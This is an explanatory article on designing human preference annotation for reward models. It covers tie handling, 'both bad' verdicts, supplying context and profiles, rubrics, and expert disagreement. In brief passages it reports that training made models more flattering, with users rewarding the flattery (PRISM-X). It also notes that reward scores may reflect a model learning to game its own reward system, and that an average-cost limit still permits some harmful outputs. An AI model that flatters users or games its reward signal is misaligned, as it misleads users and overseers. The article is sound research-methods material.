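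Including ties doesn't always make a noticeable difference. *RENEW* (Bhamidipaty, Kochenderfer and Ramamoorthy, 2026) trained models to predict what happens next in simple puzzle games, using 10,000 simulated preference labels, and compared leaving ties out with counting them as half a win each. In the box-pushing game Sokoban, including ties reduced the prediction error of an ordinary method from 0.115 to 0.086 but increased that of the researchers' own method from 0.078 to 0.085. Most of the differences were within the margin of error.

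How training handles the ties matters more in the experiments by Chen and colleagues. For each sentence, they generated 32 translations, took the best and worst as a clear pair, and took the two with the closest quality scores as a tie. They built pairs of summaries in a similar way. Ordinary DPO, which had to treat one response in each tied pair as the winner, produced worse translations and summaries when the ties were included. With the ties included, versions of DPO based on the Rao-Kupper and Davidson formulas performed about as well as ordinary DPO did without them, while changing the original model less.

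Training on ties also taught the models to recognise them. In one setting, a model trained only on clear pairs correctly classified 87% of new clear pairs but only 33% of new ties. It often gave one of two nearly equal translations almost no chance of being preferred. The Rao-Kupper version, trained on both kinds of pair, correctly classified 74.5% of the clear pairs and 71.7% of the ties.

These ties came from automatic scores, so the results may not carry over to human tie votes, which annotators can also cast because they are unsure or rushed. The gain was modest compared with discarding ties, which is common practice. Chen and colleagues cite the developers of Meta's Llama 3, who trained only on pairs with a clearly better response.

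A tie can also hide a trade-off, as when one edited image follows the instructions better and the other looks better. *EditReward* (2025) turns such a tie into two training pairs with opposite labels, and reports that this makes training smoother and gains more consistent. If the reward model gives each image a single score, however, the two opposite labels have the same effect as an ordinary tie counted twice, because their combined penalty is lowest when the images score the same. The model needs a separate score for each quality to learn the trade-off.

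### What to do with rejected pairs

The simplest option is to drop the pair, as the HelpSteer3-Preference team did whenever one annotator called both responses invalid. This prevents arbitrary labels but removes the prompts that the model handles worst. Suppose half of the prompts are hard, and both responses are bad for 50% of the hard prompts and 10% of the easy ones. Dropping those pairs reduces the share of hard prompts from 50% to 36%. A team that drops pairs should at least keep the prompts and track how often annotators reject both responses for each type of request.

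Another option is to generate new responses. If each new attempt has an 18% chance of being acceptable, like response B in the illustration, eight attempts will produce at least one acceptable response 80% of the time. Someone still has to identify it, and the scores from a reward model trained only on comparisons may not show whether the highest-scoring response is acceptable or merely the best of eight failures. New attempts also help little if the model lacks the necessary knowledge, in which case a stronger model or a web search may be a better source.

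The annotator can also write a good response. This gives two clear preference pairs, since the new response should be better than both rejected ones. Writing responses is slow, and an annotator who can recognise a wrong answer about surgery may not be able to write the right one. Human and machine writing also differ in style, so the model may learn to prefer the human style rather than better content.

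Having the model revise its own response reduces both problems. In CH-Wang and colleagues' method, the model rewrites the passages that annotators dislike. The method also did well with a single pair per response, the original and its full revision. In human evaluation, the model trained on 277 such pairs scored 147 Elo points higher than one trained on 277 ordinary comparisons, though the extra stage of training may again explain part of the gap. Nobody checked how much each revision improved the response, so after a "both bad" verdict an annotator should confirm that the revision is acceptable before it becomes a "chosen" response.

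Finally, a team can keep the rejected responses and train on the verdicts. One method that doesn't need pairs is KTO, a relative of DPO that learns from separate examples of desirable and undesirable responses. Another approach is to add a pass-or-fail penalty, like the one in the acceptability model, to the reward model's usual training.

Simply adding a pass-or-fail penalty to the comparisons may make the final model worse. When Lian and colleagues tried this for video generation, the reward model's accuracy hardly changed (78.3% with the penalty, 78.5% without), but the generator's benchmark score fell from 0.900 to 0.883. They suspect that the penalty pushed the reward model's scores towards two clusters, one for passes and one for fails, and blurred the finer differences that the generator learns from. A separate output for acceptability might avoid this, since the comparison score could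 then keep its full range, but they didn't test one.

### Acceptability first, then comparison

A form can collect both kinds of information by asking about each response separately before asking for a comparison:

1. Is response A acceptable? (Yes, no, cannot judge.)
2. Is response B acceptable? (Yes, no, cannot judge.)
3. Which is better, even if neither is acceptable? (A, B, equal, cannot judge.)

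The answers distinguish all four cases in the earlier table and preserve the ranking of two bad responses. They also reveal inconsistent judgments. If an annotator accepts A and rejects B but then prefers B, they have either made a mistake or used different standards for the two questions.

The extra questions should add little time, just as marking passages did in the study by CH-Wang and colleagues.

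Annotators may also find it easier to agree on pass-or-fail verdicts than on comparisons. Lian and colleagues had five annotators label some videos both ways. Raw agreement was 77% for pass or fail and 55% for comparisons, but this gap exaggerates the difference because people agree by chance more often when there are only two answers. Kappa, which corrects for chance, was 0.49 for pass or fail and 0.35 for comparisons. The annotators were judging fairly concrete faults, such as deformed bodies, and "acceptable" is a vaguer standard for a chatbot's advice.

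*Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (Wu, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-step form used commercially at RedNote, a Chinese social media platform whose search engine writes answers to users' questions. Experts first score each answer on basic requirements such as factual support, safety and format, then compare the answers side by side. Wu and colleagues didn't test whether the order of the steps matters. Asking about acceptability first might stop a mediocre answer from looking good just because it is next to a terrible one, especially if the form hides response B until the annotator has judged A.

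The company uses these judgments to calibrate AI judges, whose scores then guide training. The reward for an answer is

$$R = \left(\prod_{i=1}^{m} \frac{s_i + 0.01}{1.01}\right)^{1/m} \times U$$

where each *s*<sub>*i*</sub> is a score from 0 to 1 on one of *m* basic requirements and *U* is a weighted average of the other qualities, such as conciseness. An answer that meets every requirement keeps its full *U*. An answer that fails loses part of it, however concise it is.

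Compared with a plain weighted sum of all the scores, this formula raised the trained model's average score for avoiding false claims from 0.971 to 0.984 and its score for use of evidence from 0.586 to 0.709. These scores came from the same reward system that guided the training, so they may partly reflect how well the model learned to get high scores from that system. Human experts also preferred the model's answers to those of the alternatives in a blind comparison on 1,000 queries.

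Under this formula, an answer that completely fails one requirement can still keep much of its reward. It keeps 21% if there are three requirements and 60% if there are nine, the number Wu and colleagues list. A team that wants a single dangerous suggestion to remove nearly all of the reward could leave out the exponent 1/*m*, which would reduce the reward to about 1% in either case.

### Do extra options invite people to skip the work?

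Survey researchers have long debated whether to offer a "no opinion" option. Supporters expect it to keep people from inventing opinions, while critics worry that it lets people avoid the effort of working out what they think, a habit called satisficing. *The Impact of "No Opinion" Response Options on Data Quality* (Krosnick, Holbrook and colleagues, 2002) tested these ideas with nine experiments in three household surveys. "No opinion" was most common among less educated people, among people who put little effort into their answers, and on questions late in the survey. Leaving the option out didn't make answers less consistent over time. The researchers concluded that such options may not improve the data and may hide some real opinions.

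This is a serious objection to "cannot judge" and, to a lesser extent, to "equal". It applies less to "both bad", which is an opinion about the responses. Consistency is also a weaker sign of quality in preference data, since an annotator who always picks the longer of two useless answers is perfectly consistent.

Forcing a choice doesn't make careless annotators careful. It records their guesses as preferences, which can be worse than having no labels. Suppose annotators guess on 20% of pairs and are right on the rest, so 10% of labels are wrong. By the information formula, each judgment is worth (1 − 0.2)², or 0.64, of a perfect one. If every guess became "cannot judge" instead, 80% of judgments would give a perfect label and the rest would give none, for an average of 0.80. The option would therefore be worthwhile as long as the pairs that annotators skipped but would have judged correctly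 made up no more than 16% of all pairs. If only half of the guessers used the option, that limit would fall to about 7%.

A team can find out how often this happens by including gold questions in which one response is clearly acceptable and better than the other. An annotator who often answers "both bad" or "cannot judge" on these is avoiding work or has misunderstood the task. The survey results are a reason to check whether such answers become more common towards the end of a session. The form should also make rejecting both responses as much work as choosing one, for example by asking what is wrong with each. The two-step form already reduces the temptation to reject both, because annotators who do so still have to compare them.

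Some teams discourage ties for the same reason. CH-Wang and colleagues told annotators to choose a tie "very, very rarely" and to try to reach a decisive judgment. This instruction may encourage close reading, and it suits pairs with a real but subtle difference. For pairs without one, it leads to arbitrary labels, as a forced choice does.

The instruction matters most when the two models are similar, which is where Lee found ties to be concentrated. Suppose model A wins 12 of 100 comparisons, model B wins 8, and the other 80 are ties. Without the ties, A has a 60% win rate and looks clearly better. If each tie counts as half a win for both, A's rate is 52%. A report should therefore give the number of ties alongside the win rate, with "both bad" as a separate figure.

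## Supplying the context that subjective requests lack

Yeh and colleagues point out that a Lego fan and a keen shopper would prefer different answers to a request for more places to visit in San Diego. So two careful annotators can disagree without either being wrong if one imagines a family with children and the other a couple on a weekend away. If most annotators imagine the family, the reward model learns to favour Legoland for couples too.

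This pair has another problem besides missing context. The user asked for something new, but the response that recommends Legoland and the zoo partly repeats an earlier reply, which had already suggested the zoo. It's worth checking for ordinary faults like this before treating a disagreement as a matter of taste.

### Letting the person who asked judge the responses

People who write a request know what they meant by it, but outsiders often can't tell. In *Can Third-parties Read Our Emotions?* (2025), people labelled the emotions in their own social media posts, and others then labelled the same posts. The labels differed most where the text gave few clues. One author wrote only "Introducing Toki!:) He's a ringneck dove" and chose love, excitement and optimism. Authors can also be wrong, though, and most of the author labels that the researchers considered spurious were on posts with few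 clues.

Describing the person to an outsider helps only a little. Dong, Hu and Collier (2024), in *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?*, gave crowdworkers profiles of survey respondents and asked them to predict each respondent's answers to two-choice questions. The majority vote of three crowdworkers was right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Profiles often lack the relevant fact. For example, knowing that someone is a doctor is little help in predicting their favourite drink.

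The annotators for Anthropic-HH wrote their own prompts, so the original San Diego label may have been right for the person who gave it. But the dataset doesn't record what that person wanted, and a reward model given only the conversation can't learn it. A paid annotator may also have made up the request without planning a trip. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* avoids made-up requests by having participants judge responses to queries from their own ChatGPT history.

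Authors are good judges of whether a response suits them, but technical claims still need a specialist's check.

### How PRISM links ratings to people

The best-known dataset in which authors judge the responses is PRISM. Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024), in *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, describe how they built it with 1,500 participants born in 75 countries:

1. Participants completed a survey about their background, their values and how they wanted an AI model to behave.
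2. They started six conversations: two about anything, two about something important to them, and two about something controversial in their community.
3. For each opening prompt, they saw responses from up to four of 21 models and rated each on a slider from "Terrible" to "Perfect". The software recorded a score from 1 to 100 but didn't show it.
4. The conversation continued with the highest-rated model, which gave two responses to rate at each turn.
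5. Afterwards, participants rated how much qualities such as good writing had mattered to their choice, and commented on the conversation as a whole.

The resulting dataset contains 8,011 conversations with 68,371 rated responses, each linked to a participant's profile through a pseudonymous ID. The participants were all English speakers recruited through Prolific, and the sample is disproportionately White, Western and educated. The researchers also told the models to keep responses to 50 words, so the ratings provide little evidence about how people judge long answers.

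### Stating the purpose of a request

A sentence or two about why someone is asking can settle which response is better. Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, using pairs of responses whose correct label depends entirely on the context. In one example, a student wants an essay on why pineapple belongs on pizza. The response about vitamins and history is better if the essay is for a nutrition class, while the one about sales is better if it's for a business competition.

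Every pair appears with two opposite scenarios, so a model that ignores them can score only 50%. An ordinary 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 51% without the scenario and 75% with it. After training on similar examples, it scored 96%. People agreed with 95 of 100 sampled labels. GPT-4 Turbo generated the pairs, and the researchers designed them to be easy to judge with context, so adding context should help less on real requests.

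The researchers also show how much can go wrong when a model has to guess the context. Let Δ be the true score gap between two responses and Δ̂ the model's estimate. If the true context is *c* and the model guesses *ĉ*, then

$$|\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}| \le |\Delta_c - \hat{\Delta}_c| + |\hat{\Delta}_c - \hat{\Delta}_{\hat{c}}|$$

The first term on the right is the error that would remain if the model knew the context. The second is the difference that a wrong guess about the context makes. Suppose Legoland is better by 2 for a family, and the model would estimate 1.5 for a family and −1 for a couple. If it mistakes the family for a couple, its error is 3, of which 0.5 comes from poor scoring and 2.5 from the wrong guess. Asking the user about the trip would remove most of the error.

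Guessing the context afterwards helps much less. When GPT-4 wrote a plausible context for 1,000 real votes from Chatbot Arena, the trained reward model's accuracy rose only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when GPT-4 saw the vote before writing the context, but a context written that way can reveal the vote.

Some models also ignore the context they receive. The researchers told the ordinary reward model that they wanted bad examples and that poor responses should get high scores. It still agreed with 65% of the Chatbot Arena votes, when it should have agreed with well under half. The trained version agreed with 52%, which is better but still too high.

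### Adding clarifying questions and answers

Context can also be a short exchange of follow-up questions and answers before the response. For the question "Is coffee good for you?", the annotator might see that the assistant asked whether the user has hypertension and that the user said yes. In *Contextualized Evaluations*, Malaviya, Chang and colleagues (2024) had AI models write up to ten follow-up questions per request and chose one answer to each. Annotators checked whether each response met the condition set by each answer, then picked the better response or a tie.

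Three people judged each of 100 pairs per comparison. The table shows the average share who gave the most common answer:

| Models compared | No context | Context for annotators only | Context for models and annotators |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash | 70.7% | 75.0% | 76.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B | 66.0% | 71.3% | 74.7% |
| Gemma 2 27B and Jamba 1.5 Large | 71.3% | 74.0% | 74.3% |

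Three people answering at random would score between 63% and 69% if they called a tie between a third and a tenth of the time, so annotators without context agreed little more than chance would predict. The gains of 3 to 9 points are therefore meaningful if real, but only the largest was statistically significant. Agreement was higher, at 77% to 83%, on pairs where one response met more of the conditions than the other.

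Annotators who saw the context also gave fewer reasons based on style, length or formatting. But when only the annotators saw it, the winning model stayed the same in all three human comparisons. When the models also saw the context before responding, the winner changed in two of them. GPT-4o went from losing to Gemini 1.5 Flash (40% to 49%) to beating it (53% to 33%). Adding context only at the labelling stage can't help much if both responses are generic, so a team should also use it to generate the responses.

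Checking up to ten conditions per response is slow, and Malaviya and colleagues didn't test whether fewer would do. For the San Diego request, asking who is travelling may be enough.

### Attaching a user profile

A user profile can supply context for many requests. Pitis and colleagues invented five users and had GPT-4 Turbo label pairs of responses as each user would. Their trained reward model agreed with these labels 53% of the time without a profile and 80% with one. When GPT-4 Turbo inferred the profile from a user's earlier choices, agreement was 64% after two choices and 76% after 32.

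Profiles of real people are less informative. Dong and colleagues found that GPT-4 predicted PRISM participants' choices 73% of the time when given their full profiles. It did equally well when given only the least important item in each profile, so most of its accuracy probably came from picking the response that was better in general.

A profile can even mislead a judge. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, 87 people compared responses written with and without access to their personal details. They preferred the personalised response in 39% of cases and the ordinary one in 42%. When the instructions told the model to use personal details whenever possible, people preferred the ordinary response by 49% to 35%. AI judges that saw the same details chose the personalised response much more often than the users did, and correctly predicted the users' clear preferences only about 59% of the time.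 A model trained on the users' judgments reached 72.8%.

Ordinary reward models also need training before they can use a profile. *Personalized RewardBench* (Ma, Gao and colleagues, 2026) pairs a response that meets a particular user's needs with one designed to avoid them. Adding the user's raw history made standard reward models less accurate, because they had been trained only on prompts and responses. Without any profile, accuracy still reached up to 76%. This suggests that the pairs differ in more than personal fit, and human annotators rated the responses that avoided the user's needs somewhat lower for general helpfulness.

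### Recording who the annotator is

Recording an ID with each label lets a model learn from a person's earlier choices, which are more useful than demographics. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (Ryan, Shaikh and colleagues, 2025) tested both on pairs of responses from the PRISM dataset on which AI judges had disagreed. A 70-billion-parameter model predicted people's choices correctly 54.4% of the time with no information about the person, 53.9% with demographics and 57.8% with examples of past choices. A smaller model, however, gained about 3 percentage points from demographics. A reward model trained on everyone's choices together reached 63.5%, and adding a description of each person raised this only to 64.0%, a difference well within the margin of error.

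Responses tailored to individuals show a similarly small gain. Kirk, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM-X*, invited 530 PRISM participants back two years later to compare four models without knowing which was which. For each opening prompt, participants picked their favourite response:

| Model | Share of first choices |
|---|---|
| Trained on each person's own ratings | 31.8% |
| Trained on all participants' ratings | 28.5% |
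| No extra training or profile | 22.0% |
| Given the person's profile in its instructions | 17.7% |

Most of the improvement came from training on varied human ratings, and individual tuning added little. The model with the profile did worst largely because its responses were shorter. Training also made the models more flattering, and participants rewarded flattery even after the researchers adjusted for length.

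IDs are still useful for identifying whom a model serves badly. In PRISM's US sample, even the most popular model had only a 45% chance of getting a participant's highest opening rating. To compare people fairly, a team also needs several of them to judge the same prompts. *Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2025) therefore had 3,603 annotators in five countries judge responses both to shared prompts and to their own. At least ten people judged each of 2,582 prompts, and the median annotator held 26 conversations, compared with six in PRISM.

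### Choosing better prompts

Some prompts may not produce a useful preference label, whoever judges the responses. Yeh and colleagues found greetings in Anthropic-HH, as well as requests for the model to guess the user's eye colour. A team can usually drop greetings, since few people care which of two polite replies they get. Whether to drop an unanswerable question depends on the responses. If both guess an eye colour, the label is arbitrary, but if the model admits in one of them that it can't see the user, the pair is worth keeping to train honesty.

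Earlier turns need checking too. If the assistant has already misunderstood a joke or helped to plan a burglary, both new responses may continue the mistake. The team can cut the conversation before the bad reply, or replace that reply and regenerate the rest. It may also want to keep some of these conversations to teach the model to recover from mistakes, provided that at least one response corrects the error.

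Users often make subjective requests, so removing them all would go too far. In a sample of 3,580 requests from five test sets, Malaviya and colleagues classed 19% as subjective and 18% as lacking essential information. Three AI models agreed that 1,881 of the requests, or 53%, needed more context. A similar check before labelling could identify requests that need a stated purpose or an answer to a clarifying question.

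Who writes the prompts affects which topics a dataset covers. In PRISM, women and non-binary participants discussed gender and LGBTQ+ issues more than men did, and older people discussed elections and travel more than younger people did. Participants in the US asked about abortion more often than those in any other region. But people from different backgrounds also asked many of the same things. Kirk and colleagues found that 84% of small groups of similar prompts were at least as demographically mixed as random samples would be.

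Instructions to authors also strongly affected the choice of topics. When participants could talk about anything, they tended to choose recipes, travel and popular culture. When asked for controversy, they talked more about abortion and the Israel–Palestine conflict. A team that wants varied prompts should therefore vary both the authors and the instructions.

The responses must also vary, or annotators can't express their preferences. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a grieving user might want religious or secular comfort. If every response is secular, the labels can't show a preference for religious comfort. Asking one model to write four responses reflecting diverse values covered more preferences than sampling separately from 21 models.

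### Invented, private and missing context

Invented context is easy to produce, but it may not describe real users. Human checkers judged about 76% of Malaviya and colleagues' clarifying questions important and about 90% of the answer sets realistic. Simulations of whole people are less convincing. In PRISM-X, GPT-4o played each participant using their real profile. Even after reading the participant's conversations, it picked the same favourite model only 40% of the time, while participants' own ratings and rankings agreed on a favourite 69% of the time. The simulated users were also much more alike than the real ones, so a dataset built around them could replace individual tastes with stereotypes.

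Leaving context out also favors some users over others. An AI judge rated GPT-4o's default responses as more suitable for people with Western backgrounds and higher incomes, although the judge's ratings agreed only weakly to moderately with human ratings.

Real context is more reliable but reduces privacy. PRISM's pseudonyms and checks for personal information lower the risk of identifying someone but don't remove it. For *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, participants extracted an editable profile within their own ChatGPT accounts, so they never uploaded their full chat histories. Kirk and colleagues found that people also consider some ways of learning their preferences more acceptable than others. On a 100-point scale, they gave an average of 74 to methods that rely on explicit ratings or stated preferences, and 53 to methods that infer preferences from sources such as demographics or chat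 history. A stated purpose, such as "I'm travelling with two children", usually reveals less than a profile and is more relevant to the request.

The reward model must receive the same context as the annotators, or it will get opposite labels for identical inputs. The finished assistant needs the context too, and without it has to serve a mixture of users. Suppose that 70% of people asking about San Diego are families who prefer Legoland by a score gap of 1, and 30% are couples who prefer shopping by a gap of 3. Pooled labels favour Legoland 52.6% of the time, but the average score gap favours shopping by 0.2 because the couples' preference is stronger. An assistant could avoid choosing between the two by asking who is travelling or by suggesting something for each group.

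Training can prepare a model for users it has no data on. To train the individually tuned model in PRISM-X, Kirk and colleagues used each preference pair both with the participant's own identifier and with a generic identifier, which the model uses for new users.

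## Written criteria for annotators who value different things

Two annotators can know the same facts about a user and still prefer different responses. In a simplified version of the e-book request from Anthropic-HH, response A asks clarifying questions and response B immediately names a popular program. An annotator who cares most about fit picks A, and one who cares most about speed picks B. Neither has overlooked anything, so rereading the responses won't change their minds.

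A team can rank the criteria, ask annotators about each one separately, or write a rubric. A rubric describes what each score means, ideally with worked examples, including borderline cases.

### Ranking the criteria

A strict ranking works like alphabetical order. Annotators compare the responses on the first criterion and move on to the next only if the responses tie. If both e-book responses are accurate, the label depends on what comes second:

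| Order of priority | Criterion that decides | Label |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy, fit, speed | Fit | A is better |
| Accuracy, speed, fit | Speed | B is better |

If half of the annotators silently follow each order, two of them will agree on this pair only 50% of the time, the same as chance. A guideline such as "prefer a usable answer to a question" makes the second order the rule, and everyone who applies it picks B. The opposite guideline would make everyone pick A, so higher agreement doesn't show that the team chose the right order.

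*Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) describes InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. OpenAI had annotators put helpfulness above truthfulness and harmlessness when they labelled the training data, but put truthfulness and harmlessness first in the final evaluations. A very useful answer with one false detail could therefore win in the training data and lose in the evaluation.

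If truthfulness strictly ranks above helpfulness, a trivial advantage in truthfulness outweighs any advantage in helpfulness. OpenAI therefore made an exception in its evaluation guidelines. Annotators were to choose the more helpful response if it was much more helpful, only slightly less truthful or harmless, and not about a high-stakes matter such as medical advice or a loan application. In borderline cases, they had to consider which response they would rather get from a customer assistant. The exception prevents absurd labels but brings back some disagreement, because annotators must decide what "much" and "slightly" mean.

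NVIDIA's 2025 guidelines for HelpSteer3-Preference are far more detailed. Wang and colleagues had annotators rate each response from 1 to 5 on correctness, coherence, complexity, length and overall helpfulness, with a description of every point on each scale. The preference between two responses depends first on overall helpfulness, followed by correctness, coherence, length and complexity. But the helpfulness rating takes the other four into account, so annotators still decide how much each one matters.

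Under these guidelines, a clarifying question is sometimes the best response, and annotators should not mark a response as ignoring an ambiguity if it follows a natural reading of the request. The second rule favours B in the e-book pair if the program it names would suit most users.

Annotators for HelpSteer3-Preference skipped requests for unsafe content and for medical, legal or financial advice, so they rarely had to make the hardest trade-off, between helpfulness and serious harm.

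### Judging each criterion separately

Annotators don't need to agree on which values matter most if nobody asks them to pick an overall winner. Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, had crowdworkers check each response against 14 categories of harm and call it safe only if it posed no risk in any of them. The crowdworkers then ranked the responses twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. If a user asks how to become a serial killer, an annotator can rank a well-organised answer first for helpfulness and a refusal first for harmlessness, without deciding which quality matters more.

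Crowdworkers agreed on 69.0% of helpfulness judgments and 66.5% of safety judgments, but only 61.7% of judgments when they gave a single overall preference instead. If chance alone would produce 50% agreement, the kappas are 0.38, 0.33 and 0.23. Dai and colleagues also inspected a tenth of the labels and approved at least 90% of the separate judgments, but less than 80% of the overall ones. The improvement in agreement is modest, and they don't report a margin of error for it.

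The trade-off doesn't disappear, but it moves from the annotators to the training. Dai and colleagues trained one model to predict a reward *R* for helpfulness and another to predict a cost *C* for harm, where a cost above zero means that the response is unsafe. The language model then learns to produce responses with a high value of

$$R - \lambda C$$

The weight λ rises when the average cost is above a set limit and falls when it is below. Suppose a detailed but risky response has a reward of 3 and a cost of 1, while a cautious one has a reward of 1 and a cost of −1. Each response's score is its reward minus λ times its cost. With λ = 0.5, the risky response scores higher, 2.5 to 1.5. With λ = 2, the cautious one does, 3 to 1. Developers can set the balance between reward and cost by choosing the limit, instead of leaving it to each annotator. But because the limit applies to the average,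 the model can still produce a few harmful responses if the rest are safe enough.

Separate labels also led to a safer model. According to GPT-4's comparisons, training a 7-billion-parameter model on the overall preferences made it more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Part of Safe RLHF's advantage came from adjusting the weight during training. When Dai and colleagues kept the separate labels but fixed the weight in advance, none of the seven weights they tried worked as well.

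Different criteria often favour different responses, which a single label can't record. In *SurveyLens* (2026), experts compared automatically written literature surveys on outline, content and references. An expert who preferred one survey for its content also preferred its outline 69.4% of the time, but its references only 55.6% of the time. Unrelated judgments would match about 50% of the time.

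Splitting a judgment into separate criteria doesn't guarantee that annotators will agree on each one. In *Exposía* (2026), two instructors graded students' research proposals on 36 criteria, and their chance-corrected agreement (alpha) was only 0.198. Their scores were usually close, with a weighted agreement of 0.787 before the correction, but alpha can still be low when most proposals get similar scores. Agreement was weakest on content criteria such as motivation and methodology, which are harder to define than criteria such as whether the title page is complete.

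### Rubrics with worked and borderline cases

Naming a criterion, or even defining it, may do little to make annotators apply it in the same way. Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021), in *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, randomly divided 60 people into three groups and had every group label the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not:

| Instructions | Raw agreement | Kappa |
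|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| Apply a short definition of hate speech | 72.5% | 0.15 |
| Apply detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |

The short definition produced no more agreement than asking for personal opinions, and the two groups didn't differ systematically in which posts they disagreed about. Annotators apparently filled the gaps in the definition with their own views. The experiment tested only one set of guidelines on one topic, and preference pairs may involve more criteria than hate speech does. It measured agreement, so it doesn't show whether the detailed guidelines defined hate speech correctly.

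Worked examples can settle questions that definitions leave open. One example in the HelpSteer3-Preference guidelines concerns the winner of the Euro 2024 football tournament. The first response correctly names Spain but gets the date and city wrong. The second gets the date and city right but names England. The first is better despite having more errors, because the user wanted to know who won. Annotators can learn from this example to judge errors by their effect on the answer instead of counting them.

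By 2026, some rubrics had become long checklists written for specific tasks. The legal AI company Harvey explained the purpose of 84 items in five of its rubrics, or about 17 per rubric. *JudgmentBench* (2026) compares such rubrics with pairwise choices. In 66.9% of pairwise choices, annotators preferred the output designed to be better. Rubric scores put the outputs in the right order in only 16 to 18 of 30 tasks, depending on which quality levels were compared.

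With only 30 tasks, the rubric result has a margin of error of about 18 percentage points, and the two figures don't measure exactly the same thing. Still, the result gives no reason to assume that adding up scores on a long checklist identifies the better response more reliably than asking for a choice. A team can use a rubric to tell annotators what to look for and still ask them to choose a winner.

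*Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026) suggests that comparisons are more useful for vaguer criteria. Five experts judged paintings both by scoring them and by comparing them in pairs. They agreed more when comparing, and the advantage was largest for overall quality and conception and smallest for colouring.

*Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that adding examples and context to a rubric significantly improved AI judges' agreement with people, though the effect depended on the subject and the AI model. This result doesn't show whether the same changes would make people agree more with one another.

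Another approach is to derive the rubric from people's choices. For *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026), three experts compared each of 5,651 pairs of long research reports. The researchers used these preferences to train a model that writes a rubric for each request. Its rubrics predicted experts' preferences on new pairs 65.7% of the time. The experts agreed with each other more on law and regulation (kappa 0.503) than on the arts (0.348), so their choices in the arts reflect less of a shared standard for a rubric to capture.

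### How much freedom annotators keep

Written principles can pull in different directions or say nothing about the difference between two responses. Buyl, Khalaf and colleagues (2025), in *AI Alignment at Your Discretion*, measure how much freedom this leaves annotators, which they compare to the discretion of judges. They took 21 principles, such as "be helpful" and "reject cruelty", and asked GPT-4o which response in each pair better followed each principle. GPT-4o could also express no preference. There are three possible results:

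- Consensus: at least one principle favours a response, and none favours the other.
- Conflict: some principles favour one response and some favour the other.
- Indifference: no principle favours either response.

For example, "take an aspirin" may be more helpful than "see a doctor", but the second follows the principle of referring people to experts. The principles conflicted in 15% to 20% of the pairs from Peking University's PKU-SafeRLHF dataset and the harmlessness part of Anthropic-HH.

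When principles conflict, annotators' choices show which ones they put first. Buyl and colleagues count how often annotators side with each principle over each of the others, then use the Bradley-Terry formula to turn these counts into a weight for each principle. If annotators choose harmlessness over helpfulness in 70 of 100 conflicts, the gap between the two weights is 0.85. If they chose harmlessness every time, no finite gap would be large enough.

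In Anthropic-HH, rejecting conspiracy theories, racism and cruelty ranked highest, while being helpful, being obedient and protecting free speech ranked lowest. No principle won or lost all of its conflicts. A team with written priorities can run the same calculation on its own labels. If harmlessness is supposed to come first but wins only 70% of its conflicts, annotators are either misapplying the order or often using its exceptions.

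Annotators contradicted the principles in 28.9% of the consensus cases in Anthropic-HH and in 14% to 20% of those in PKU-SafeRLHF, depending on whether the label was for safety, helpfulness or overall preference. Buyl and colleagues call these choices arbitrary, which goes too far, because the annotators weren't working from these 21 principles and a consensus can rest on a single principle while the other 20 favor neither response. GPT-4o may also have misjudged some pairs. DeepSeek-V3, another AI model, contradicted the consensus in 15.6% of cases in Anthropic-HH. Some of the human labels will have been slips.

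Reward models trained on the human labels learned priorities similar to the annotators'. In Anthropic-HH, they reversed the annotators' order for 14% to 21% of pairs of principles. Language models trained with those reward models reversed far more, 44% and 71% of pairs, about as many as before training. But the researchers had these models choose between responses and didn't examine what they wrote, so the training may have changed their own responses more than their choices.

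Rewriting the principles can reduce this freedom but probably won't remove it. Buyl and colleagues point out that adding principles leaves fewer pairs undecided but may create new conflicts. Making the principles more specific reduces conflicts but leaves more pairs that no principle covers.

### Experts with different philosophies

Hiring specialists can help when annotators lack knowledge, but specialists may still disagree about what a good response should do. In *Expert Evaluation and the Limits of Human Feedback in Mental Health AI Safety Testing* (Jafari, Rust and colleagues, 2026), three certified psychiatrists rated 360 responses from four AI models to invented mental health messages. They used a detailed rubric with eight criteria, and before rating they spent 90 minutes discussing the scales and practising together.

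Agreement among the psychiatrists was poor. The intraclass correlation, which estimates how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between responses rather than from the raters, ranged from 0.087 to 0.295 across the eight criteria. Values below 0.40 are usually considered poor. The psychiatrists disagreed most about responses that might reinforce hallucinations or support suicidal thoughts, and least about responses to behaviour related to ADHD.

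Interviews suggested why. One psychiatrist first asked whether a response could hurt someone. Another cared most about whether it would encourage the user to seek help, since a safe but cold response might make them close the chat. The third focused on the user's culture and circumstances.

The psychiatrists disagreed most on whether the AI made its limits clear. The third psychiatrist gave a high score only if the response said that it came from an AI and not a professional, and gave 332 of the 360 responses a 2 out of 5. The first was satisfied if the response didn't claim to be therapy and suggested professional help. The first gave 170 responses a 4, and the third gave 163 of those a 2. Averaging a 4 and a 2 gives a 3, which matches neither psychiatrist's view.

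Jafari and colleagues conclude that more practice wouldn't have resolved the disagreement, because someone would have had to give up a defensible clinical philosophy. The interviews support this on the question of limits. The evidence is weaker for the other criteria, because each philosophy is represented by one person and nobody rated the same response twice, so some of the low agreement could come from inconsistency or differences in strictness. The researchers describe their result as an existence proof and call for studies with more experts.

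A more precise rubric could still have helped. The psychiatrists would probably agree on whether a response says it comes from an AI and whether it recommends professional help. If the form asked these as two yes-or-no questions, the labels would be more reliable, and the developers could decide openly whether a response needs one or both. They would still be choosing between clinical philosophies, but the choice wouldn't depend on which psychiatrist happened to rate the response.

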